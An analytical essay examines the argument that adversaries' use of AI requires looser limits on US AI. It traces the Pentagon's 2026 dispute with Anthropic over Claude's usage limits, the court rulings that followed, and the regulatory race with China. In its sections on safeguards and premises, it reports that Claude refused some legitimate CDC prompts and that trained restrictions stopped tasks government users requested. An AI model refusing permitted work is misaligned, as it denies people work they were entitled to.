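# The argument that adversaries require less constrained AI

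## The argument, its premises and what counts as a constraint

Officials, companies and commentators often argue that their side must loosen the limits on its artificial intelligence because an adversary will use AI without such limits. This is the less-constraint argument. It has a military version, about weapons and the software that armed forces run on, and a regulatory version, about safety rules for the companies that build AI. A constraint is anything that deliberately limits what an AI system does or what people may use it for.

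One official statement of the argument is the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth sent to commanders and senior officials on 9 January 2026. Hegseth heads the US Defense Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Under the heading "Speed Wins", he told the recipients to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If Hegseth meant alignment in this sense, he was asking the department to put AI systems into service before anyone has shown that they behave as intended, because in his view deploying them late would do more damage than a system that misbehaves.

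That reading is likely but not certain. Hegseth never defines "alignment", and the word can also mean agreement between departments, in which case he is complaining about slow coordination. Two paragraphs later, though, he lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, so the practical effect is much the same. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* says the memorandum frames procedural safeguards as liabilities, which seems fair. The article goes too far in adding that the department will measure success only by the rate of adoption, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact".

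The sentence on speed does not mention an adversary, but Hegseth writes elsewhere of a race and of updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. In a speech at SpaceX the same month, he said that "potential adversaries are running a wartime arms race", Townhall reported. Neither remark claims that rivals put fewer constraints on their AI, and the memorandum describes the United States as ahead. Officials usually leave out steps when they state the argument, so a reader who wants to test it has to fill them in.

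### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. A rival has, or will have, AI that is less constrained than ours.
2. The constraint in question costs us capability.
3. That capability matters in a real confrontation, and not just in a demonstration or a test score.
4. Removing the constraint gains more than it risks.
5. No narrower remedy would do, such as an exception for certain users, a different model for one task, or a quicker route to approval.

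Therefore we must remove the constraint.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If the rival is as constrained as we are, the argument no longer depends on the adversary and becomes an ordinary complaint that a rule is a nuisance, though that complaint may be a good one. If the constraint has no drawback, removing it gains us nothing. If its drawback has no bearing on a fight, the rival gains no edge from doing without it. A constraint can also have a real drawback and still prevent something worse, such as attacks on the wrong people, and then removing it leaves us weaker. And if a narrower remedy would fix the drawback, removing the constraint may be convenient, but it isn't necessary.

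Someone who thinks each of the five premises is 80 percent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33 percent. At 95 percent each, the chance is about 77 percent. The premises are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that each premise can be likely even when it is unlikely that all five hold.

Supporters reasonably reply that the stakes are lopsided. The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* records a debate in which the team defending US strategy argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. On this view, the country cannot wait for proper legislation, and an imperfect strategy now is better than a perfect one later. If losing the race is bad enough, premise 4 can hold even where the gain from removing a constraint is small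 or doubtful. But high stakes do not support premise 2, since a constraint that does not reduce capability is not worth removing, whatever the stakes. High stakes also count both for and against premise 4, since the opposing team questioned whether rapid acceleration would bring security or escalation.

Premise 5 tends to get the least attention, but US procurement law contains a version of it. In March 2026 the Defense Department used two statutes to exclude Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude family of AI models, after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, found nothing in the record about which such measures the department had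 considered. A month later a divided federal appeals court ruled against Anthropic under the other statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude. Both cases were about dropping a supplier, but dropping a constraint raises the same question of whether the trouble of looking for a narrower remedy counts as a reason not to look.

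### Kinds of constraint

"Removing constraints" can mean at least six different things, and different people have the power to do each of them.

Trained behaviour is stored in the model's numerical parameters, which training sets, so changing it at its source takes more training. The D.C. Circuit gives two examples in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Anthropic has disabled Claude from performing specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons, and it also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of general principles. A refusal occurs when a model declines a request because it judges the request unsafe or against policy, not because it lacks the ability.

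Real-time filters are separate software that monitors a model's inputs and outputs while the model runs and can intervene. An operator can switch a filter off without changing the model.

Usage policies are contract terms that prohibit customers from using a supplier's model in certain ways. Hegseth's memorandum requires the department's AI contracts to include "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the supplier's policy prohibits.

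Human approval is a rule that a person must authorise an attack, or some other serious action, before the system takes it. The D.C. Circuit describes how a model like Claude could identify a military target, determine that the criteria for engaging it are met, and launch the strike. Under a human approval rule, a person would have to authorise the launch. Without that person, the system is an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets with no further human action once someone has activated it. Human approval is different from a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, accused the company of seeking an "approval role" in operations. He later explained that this referred to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its usage policy if the department called in real time. That would have been a contract term, and it would not have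 changed a commander's own duty to authorise a strike.

Testing before fielding limits when, and sometimes whether, a force may use a system. Laws on developers, such as a requirement to test a model before release, bind the company whoever its customer is, and only the state can lift them. Such laws are easy to confuse with custom. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, recalls in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, that the Biden administration sent the most advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing. A company could have withdrawn without any change in the law.

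### The safeguards on Claude and Claude Gov

Lin's order in the Anthropic case describes how several of these constraints apply to a single product. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security customers. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* summarises a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy that Anthropic fine-tuned Claude Sonnet to match the classified environment. Fine-tuning is a further, smaller round of training on an existing model.

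| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably | Dedicated models, at least one of them fine-tuned for classified work |
| Real-time safeguards | Detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and in some cases intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see; cannot intervene or affect the model |
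| Usage policy | The standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions: allows foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but bars mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

The dispute was over the two prohibitions at the end of the last row. Lin found them to be "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them and cannot directly see how the department uses the model. Once a model is installed on the department's systems, the company cannot access, alter or shut it down.

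This matters for premise 2. If the department and Anthropic had removed both prohibitions, Claude Gov would have run exactly as before. Any loss of capability has to come from somewhere other than the model, and the most likely source is doubt among the people using it. The D.C. Circuit gave this real weight, because a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Lin found the same episode less troubling. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use, but nobody identified any step to stop it, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, then confirmed that Anthropic had no objection. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for either of the barred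 purposes. A ban on uses the customer does not plan has little effect today, though a military planner could fairly reply that those plans may change in a war.

The government has a stronger case on trained behaviour. The D.C. Circuit noted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, where Claude refused some prompts. The agency was using the commercial model, and once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to enable suitable use. The incident therefore supports premise 2, since the refusals interfered with legitimate work, but counts against premise 5, since a narrower remedy was available.

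The government also feared that Anthropic could quietly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model, whatever the contract said. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today". An "any lawful use" clause gives no protection against such a change, because it governs what the customer may do and doesn't alter the model's trained refusals. Testing gives some protection. As the District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out, the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision, and the record did not explain why those tests would miss a hidden change. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing among the blockers, which is a little awkward because a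 department that fears hidden constraints in its models needs testing more than most.

### Three senses of "capability"

Premises 2 and 3 both depend on the meaning of "capability", which people use for what a model can do, what it is willing to do, and how fast and cheaply it does it.

Hegseth has used or implied all of them. At a meeting with Anthropic in February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to exclude the company. In the January speech, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he refused to employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars", which is a complaint about willingness or permission. The memorandum's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release is about speed.

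Most constraints act mainly on one of these. Trained refusals and filters limit what the system will do. Whether safety training also reduces what a model can do is an empirical question. Human approval and testing take time. A usage policy doesn't change any of the three in the model itself.

Mixing the senses makes the argument look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a headquarters gives 100 tasks to each of two models. Our model can do 90 but refuses 5 of those, so it completes 85. The rival's model refuses nothing but can do only 70, so it is less constrained and also less capable. Removing our model's refusals would raise its total from 85 to 90, a useful gain, but we were already ahead because our model is more capable. Those 5 tasks could still matter more than all the rest if the battle depends on them, so premise 3 needs separate support.

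Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was a claim about what Claude can do. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If he was right, removing the prohibition would only have allowed the department to field an autonomous weapon that didn't work reliably. If he was wrong, testing could have shown it.

### Arguments that are easily mistaken for it

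Three other arguments often appear in the same speeches and documents, and each can be sound when the less-constraint argument is not. Two features help to distinguish the less-constraint argument from them. It would no longer work if every rival adopted our rules, and its conclusion is that someone should remove a constraint.

President Trump claimed that elected officials, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses AI. When he ordered agencies to stop using Claude, he wrote that such decisions belong to the commander-in-chief. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the case more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty. This argument would hold even without rivals. Amodei conceded much of it, stating that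 the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument doesn't settle how many constraints there should be, because elected officials can impose limits as well as lift them, and could put the same two prohibitions in a statute. Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress involved, and Nguyen wants it to write into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the revised rules on autonomous weapons.

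The case against depending on a single supplier is a separate argument. It too needs no foreign rival, because a sole supplier can fail or raise its prices in peacetime. The remedy is more suppliers. As Nguyen describes it, Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 takes this approach by quickly bringing in several competing firms so that none becomes a choke point. That tends to weaken premise 5, because a force with four models can give a task that one refuses to another without removing any constraint. But if the government makes every supplier accept the same terms, adding suppliers is no longer an alternative to removing the constraint. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation.

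A separate argument is for building AI faster. It does depend on a rival, but most of the measures it supports have no bearing on safeguards. The bulk of Hegseth's memorandum is of this kind, with orders on computing power, access to data and hiring. In the Belfer Center debate, both teams agreed that faster development was crucial but disagreed about strategy, so accepting the race does not commit anyone to looser guardrails. The argument for speed overlaps with the argument for fewer constraints only where time is saved by cutting back on checks. For example, the department might meet its 30-day target for new models and still test everything properly if it has enough evaluators and test ranges, but otherwise it can meet the target only by testing less.

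## The military version, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, at an event covered by the NZ Herald, Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense and the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI, promised that the United States would not "delegate lethal authority to a machine". He said that authoritarian regimes might do so, because weapons that decide whom to kill concentrate the ability to act in a handful of leaders, but he did not think the United States should follow them. The US military, by contrast, relies heavily on the judgment of its troops.

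On this account, politics explains the difference between the two sides. A dictator who distrusts junior officers has a reason to want autonomous weapons even if they fight no better than soldiers, so the dictator's choice is weak evidence that they are worth having. Work's wider plan, the Third Offset Strategy, also gave little reason to copy rivals, because it aimed to offset their strengths by other means.

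Work allowed one exception, for things that happen faster than people can react, and gave cyber and electronic warfare as examples. The exception is narrow but has no clear limit, because anyone who can show that another kind of combat has become too fast for people can ask for the same exception.

Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* reports a May 2017 speech in which Work explained what the rule would mean for a real weapon. A person would launch it with a prioritized list of, say, five targets. If it couldn't find the fifth, it would dive into the ocean or self-destruct rather than pick another target. The machine could do much of the work, but a person would still decide what it was allowed to attack. Work also defended operational testing, which the department uses to convince itself that a machine will reliably do what people expect. Hegseth later counted such testing among the blockers.

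The reporter objected that an enemy whose weapons shoot first might beat a country whose weapons wait for permission. David Hanson, who ran a robotics company, added that if one country held back, its adversaries would have an incentive to build more complex machines "that would be out of control", since these could give them a crushing advantage. But a machine out of control is also a danger to its owner. Work answered that he expected Americans working with American machines to beat AI designed by rigid authoritarians, though he admitted that there was no guarantee. Later, more hardline versions of the argument depend on his forecast being wrong.

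### From doubts about a treaty to machines that decide

Work later became vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google head Eric Schmidt chaired. In its *Final Report* (2021), the Commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. It thought that states would struggle to define what they were banning and that nobody could verify compliance. Verification is a serious problem because a weapon that needs human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. The Commission also expected any commitment from Russia or China to be empty. It believed that existing US procedures could keep such weapons safe and lawful, and it saw little evidence that competitors had equally rigorous ones.

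In this version, the adversary's conduct is a reason not to sign a treaty, but not yet a reason to remove a constraint that the United States already has. The Commission supported autonomous weapons on the assumption that they would be properly designed and tested, and that a human commander or operator would authorise their use. It also wanted the United States to affirm that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. That is a little hard to reconcile with the view that their promises would be empty. The best answer is probably that no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war on its behalf, so Russia and China would have their own reasons to keep a promise about nuclear weapons.

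In *Beyond Belief*, an article from the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue for machines empowered to make lethal decisions. Work had ruled this out for the United States, and the Commission had not asked for it.

The article's position requires two assumptions that the Commission's does not. An adversary must actually field weapons that decide for themselves, and those weapons must beat ones that wait for a person to decide. Distrust of Russian and Chinese promises lends some support to the first assumption. It is irrelevant to the second, a question about combat that Work had answered the other way. The article did not set US policy, but it shows how much the claim had changed among military writers in eight years.

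### What the January 2026 memorandum orders

Hegseth's strategy memorandum for the Department of War, dated 9 January 2026, contains three orders that bear directly on constraints. The department's chief digital and AI office must get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat that speed as a primary criterion when buying models. The under secretary for research and engineering must set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive non-statutory requirements. Within 180 days, by early July, the department must write the "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

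The clause removes limits that suppliers have set, and the board can waive limits that the department has set for itself, so together they can leave only the law as a constraint. The department's rules on autonomous weapons are policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive them. However, the memorandum doesn't mention those rules, and Hegseth may have had more routine barriers in mind, such as the approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks.

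The limits could matter a good deal for the systems Hegseth wants. One of his seven priority projects is a network of AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth gives different kinds of reasons for these orders. He justifies the 30-day rule by the race, since the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The paragraph that orders the "any lawful use" clause doesn't mention an adversary. In it, he criticizes "utopian idealism" and "ideological 'tuning'", then requires models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This order would make just as much sense if the United States had no rivals, because Hegseth is asserting that the department, not its suppliers, should decide what is off limits. A sympathetic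 reader can still infer from the rest of the document that the race justifies this order too, and Hegseth probably meant readers to do so.

### The two limits and the February deadline

The department began asking Anthropic for such a clause before Hegseth signed the memorandum. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the request came in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff. Relations had been good until then. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In the GenAI.mil talks, the department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

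On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude was not reliable enough. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. His surveillance argument is an objection to the "any lawful use" clause itself, because if the law has not been updated for a new technology, the clause permits harmful uses that the law does not yet prohibit.

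Anthropic also held, as a matter of principle, that giving up the two limits would erode the purpose for which its founders had started the company. This makes the department's frustration easier to understand, since tests cannot settle a dispute about a supplier's values the way they can settle one about a model's reliability.

Starting in December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

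Lin, who later heard the California case, thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The department could reasonably reply that an essential supplier that might refuse is more dangerous than one it can easily replace. But that reply fits poorly with Hegseth's remark that he had many other vendors to choose from.

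Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Defense Department and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced on social media that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with it.

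Other companies appear to have been more willing. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. That deal allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. If OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" clause and the layer works, it gave up a contractual constraint but kept a technical one, which would be one of the narrower remedies that premise 5 is about.

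### The department's reasons

After the announcements, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the contract language, saying "I think we are very close here". The determination was based on two statutes, so it amounted to two designations.

Both courts drew the department's reasons mainly from Michael's memorandum, and most of them have little to do with a foreign adversary.

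| Reason | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms would constrain the department more than the law does | Authority |
| Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations | Authority |
| Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaves, during a war | Dependence on a supplier |
| Claude is a black box that might hide biases or get worse as Anthropic adds new data | Dependence on a supplier |
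| An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation | Authority and dependence |
| Anthropic argued its case in the press | Trust |
| "The threat environment", a phrase in one of Michael's emails | An adversary |

Bot Mutiny adds that, according to media reports Anthropic put before the appeals court, the executive's question concerned the 3 January operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. A commander could reasonably share that worry during an operation, but it is about the supplier and would be just as strong if the enemy's AI were more constrained than Claude.

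The same goes for nearly every reason in the table. If Russia and China adopted Anthropic's two limits, only the last reason, which Lin described as "a single, elliptical reference", might weaken. Elsewhere the department's side has relied on an adversary more openly, as in the hypothetical missile attack that leaves 90 seconds to respond.

An unreliable supplier matters far more in war than in peacetime, so supporters of the department can say that all of these reasons ultimately concern an enemy. This justifies wanting a dependable supplier, but it does not show that the department needs a model with fewer constraints than its enemies' models.

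### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to be filed only in the federal appeals court in Washington. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the designation at issue in California unprecedented. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

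The statute before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions identified the threats as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition.

By then the government had also stopped relying on the allegation that Anthropic had a back door into models running on the department's systems, and had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, which Lin found hard to reconcile with the government's behaviour. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer and more powerful model.

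Lin's ruling on free speech had two stages, the first of which required Anthropic to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and in Michael's memorandum, which tied the rising risk to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. It pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the trouble started only when the company refused a contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the two limits had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also said that it feared hidden changes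 to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing.

That last inference seems a bit too strong. A department that fears hidden changes may fear them less from a supplier that has just agreed to its terms. The timing is better evidence. It is hard to explain why limits that had been acceptable for two years became a security threat only after the argument reached the newspapers, or why the punishment came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

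She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing before acting, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. But she did not rule that the department must accept the two limits. It can still choose another supplier and insist on "any lawful use."

### The ruling in Washington

In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI during an active conflict. On 25 September, it ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

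The statute in this case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. According to the D.C. Circuit, it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its use. That definition does not include the word "adversary". The case therefore depended on whether a person can manipulate a product openly and with good intentions.

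The majority thought so. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) gives the two definitions the majority relied on. To manipulate is to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and to deny is to decline to grant or allow. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, dislikes the result, but its account of the reasoning is clear. Claude's trained restrictions stop it from doing some of what its users ask, and under the majority's definitions that is enough, however noble Anthropic's motives.

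Anthropic answered that it has no back door and no remote kill switch. The majority replied that the company reshapes Claude's behaviour with each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The two courts disagree less here than they appear to, because Lin was describing a model already installed on the department's systems, which Anthropic cannot alter, and Katsas was describing the next one, which Anthropic has yet to train. They do differ over how much the department's own testing of each new version helps. Lin gave it considerable weight. At the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model would remain unpredictable. Tests are an imperfect guide to what any supplier's large model will do, including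 whichever one replaces Claude.

The majority held that any failure to give advance notice had done no harm, because earlier notice would only have let Anthropic make its unsuccessful case sooner. The department sent the company its supporting materials on 19 March, the company responded, and Hegseth rejected its case on 3 June. The majority also believed that courts owe the executive more deference on national security, and that it was Hegseth's job to weigh the risks of a new technology.

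On free speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favours more regulation of AI. This differs from Lin's conclusion, though perhaps less than it seems, because Lin had mainly asked whether the government was punishing Anthropic for making this dispute public. A government could punish a company for that even if it was indifferent to the company's views on regulation.

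The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so only one of the two designations remained in place, though both were based on the same conduct.

Henderson dissented over the meaning of "manipulate" in the statute. The word comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she argued that, read alongside those terms and the law's legislative history, it covers subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had told the department exactly what its limits were. On the majority's reading, Henderson wrote, a contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department considers too restrictive poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

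The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in the earlier statute, and presumably meant something by the change. Henderson can accept that and still be right, since a domestic company with no foreign ties can also commit sabotage. Her reading also preserves a meaningful limit on who meets the definition. Every leading AI company trains its models to refuse certain requests, so on the majority's reading all of them could qualify as supply-chain risks, and an agency head would decide which to exclude. The required finding on less intrusive measures offers some protection, but the majority did not make it hard to satisfy.

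### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that in its petition Anthropic accused the majority of giving the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also repeated the complaint that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and argued that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent and with Lin's ruling.

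Frazier (2026) has since argued, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind. Thayer, who filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, takes the department's side on the substance but agrees with Lin that invoking "national security" cannot end judicial review. Those who filed briefs for Anthropic included former service secretaries, retired senior officers and Leon Panetta, a former secretary of defense. Their support shows that people who have run the armed forces disagree about whether the military needed this, though it doesn't make the company right about the law.

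The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive, which is a small sample. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. If Anthropic overturns it, the department could still decline to buy Claude and demand "any lawful use" from other suppliers, but it could no longer use that law to treat a supplier's open refusal as a threat to national security.

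## The claim that safety rules will lose the AI race to China

The regulatory version of the less-constraint argument is about safety laws for AI developers. The adversary is almost always China, and politicians name it far more openly than the Defense Department did when it excluded Anthropic. They claim that safety rules slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so the United States will lose its lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, thinks the argument is wrong, but he has collected many examples of officials and companies making it.

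### From "dominance" to guardrails

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety soon after returning to office, and on 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that keeping the American lead requires AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and he set a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Neither statement explains how safety rules help a rival. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made that argument four days later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model comparable to one of OpenAI's best. He complained that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

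Vice President JD Vance made the argument at a summit in Paris on 11 February. He warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance and military purposes. Losing a useful industry would hurt a country even if it had no enemies, and only the second warning makes that loss a matter of national security.

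In March, OpenAI argued in a submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan that state AI laws could burden developers and weaken national security. It described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law that would override state laws on the most advanced models. Both companies would save money if the government adopted their proposals, which is a reason to seek independent evidence for their claims, though it doesn't refute them.

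Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing in May called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, also said she wanted to beat China, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". They disagreed more about which rules would slow AI development than about whether there is a race.

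Much of the companies' complaint is about the number of different state laws rather than their strictness. That complaint is fair whether or not the United States is competing with China. One national standard would fix the problem, and it could be as strict as any state's. On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives instead passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

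The ban never became law, and in December Trump tried again with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), in which he accused Biden of trying to "paralyze this industry". One commentator, in *AI 147 Flash Forward*, read the order as an attempt to get as close to a moratorium on state laws as the administration could. Participants in the Belfer Center debate noted that Congress would still have to write the national standard. Until it does, stopping the states removes constraints without replacing them. By September 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were pressing ahead anyway.

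By then the companies' leaders had changed their position. In 2023 Dario Amodei had told the Senate that pausing American development would only hand power to adversaries. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay calling for slower development, partly because AI is increasingly able to build its own successors. Altman agreed, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, describes a statement in which about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies asked the US government to help pace progress.

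On 13 September, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. According to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he answered that the United States was ahead and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins". The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and took credit for stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Boak mentions a temporary ban on one of the company's more advanced models. Such a ban also constrains a developer, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that constraints will lose the race to China.

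Trump softened his position in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) quotes an interview in which CBS asked him whether the country should accept AI's risks in order to stay ahead of China. "I don't mind guardrails," Trump replied, as long as the rules did not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China. He added, wrongly, that China had no such restrictions. It has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. On this view, some rules are acceptable if they do little to slow the United States in the race, so the dispute is about how much delay a given rule would cause and how much the American lead can absorb.

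### How a short delay could matter

Supporters of the argument can point out that compliance takes time and staff. Engineers who document a model for a regulator have less time to build the next one. Much of this work is the same for a company of 20 people as for one of 5,000, so it burdens start-ups most. Companies can also move abroad, taking their investment and researchers with them.

The lead may also compound. The company with the best model can attract the most customers and spend their money on bigger data centers, and customers who have built a model into their software find it expensive to switch. The best reason to worry about falling behind is that better AI may speed up the research that produces the next generation, though Amodei cites the same possibility as a reason to slow down.

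The effect of a safety rule on the American lead depends on whether the rule delays releases or slows development. Suppose that capability, on some measure, doubles every six months, and that the United States is 12 months ahead. American models are then four times as capable as Chinese ones. If a safety review holds back every American release by one month, the lead falls to 11 months and the ratio to about 3.6. The lead shrinks no further, as long as developers keep working on the next model during the review. A rule that slows development by 10 percent shortens the lead by 1.2 months every year, so after ten years the lead is gone.

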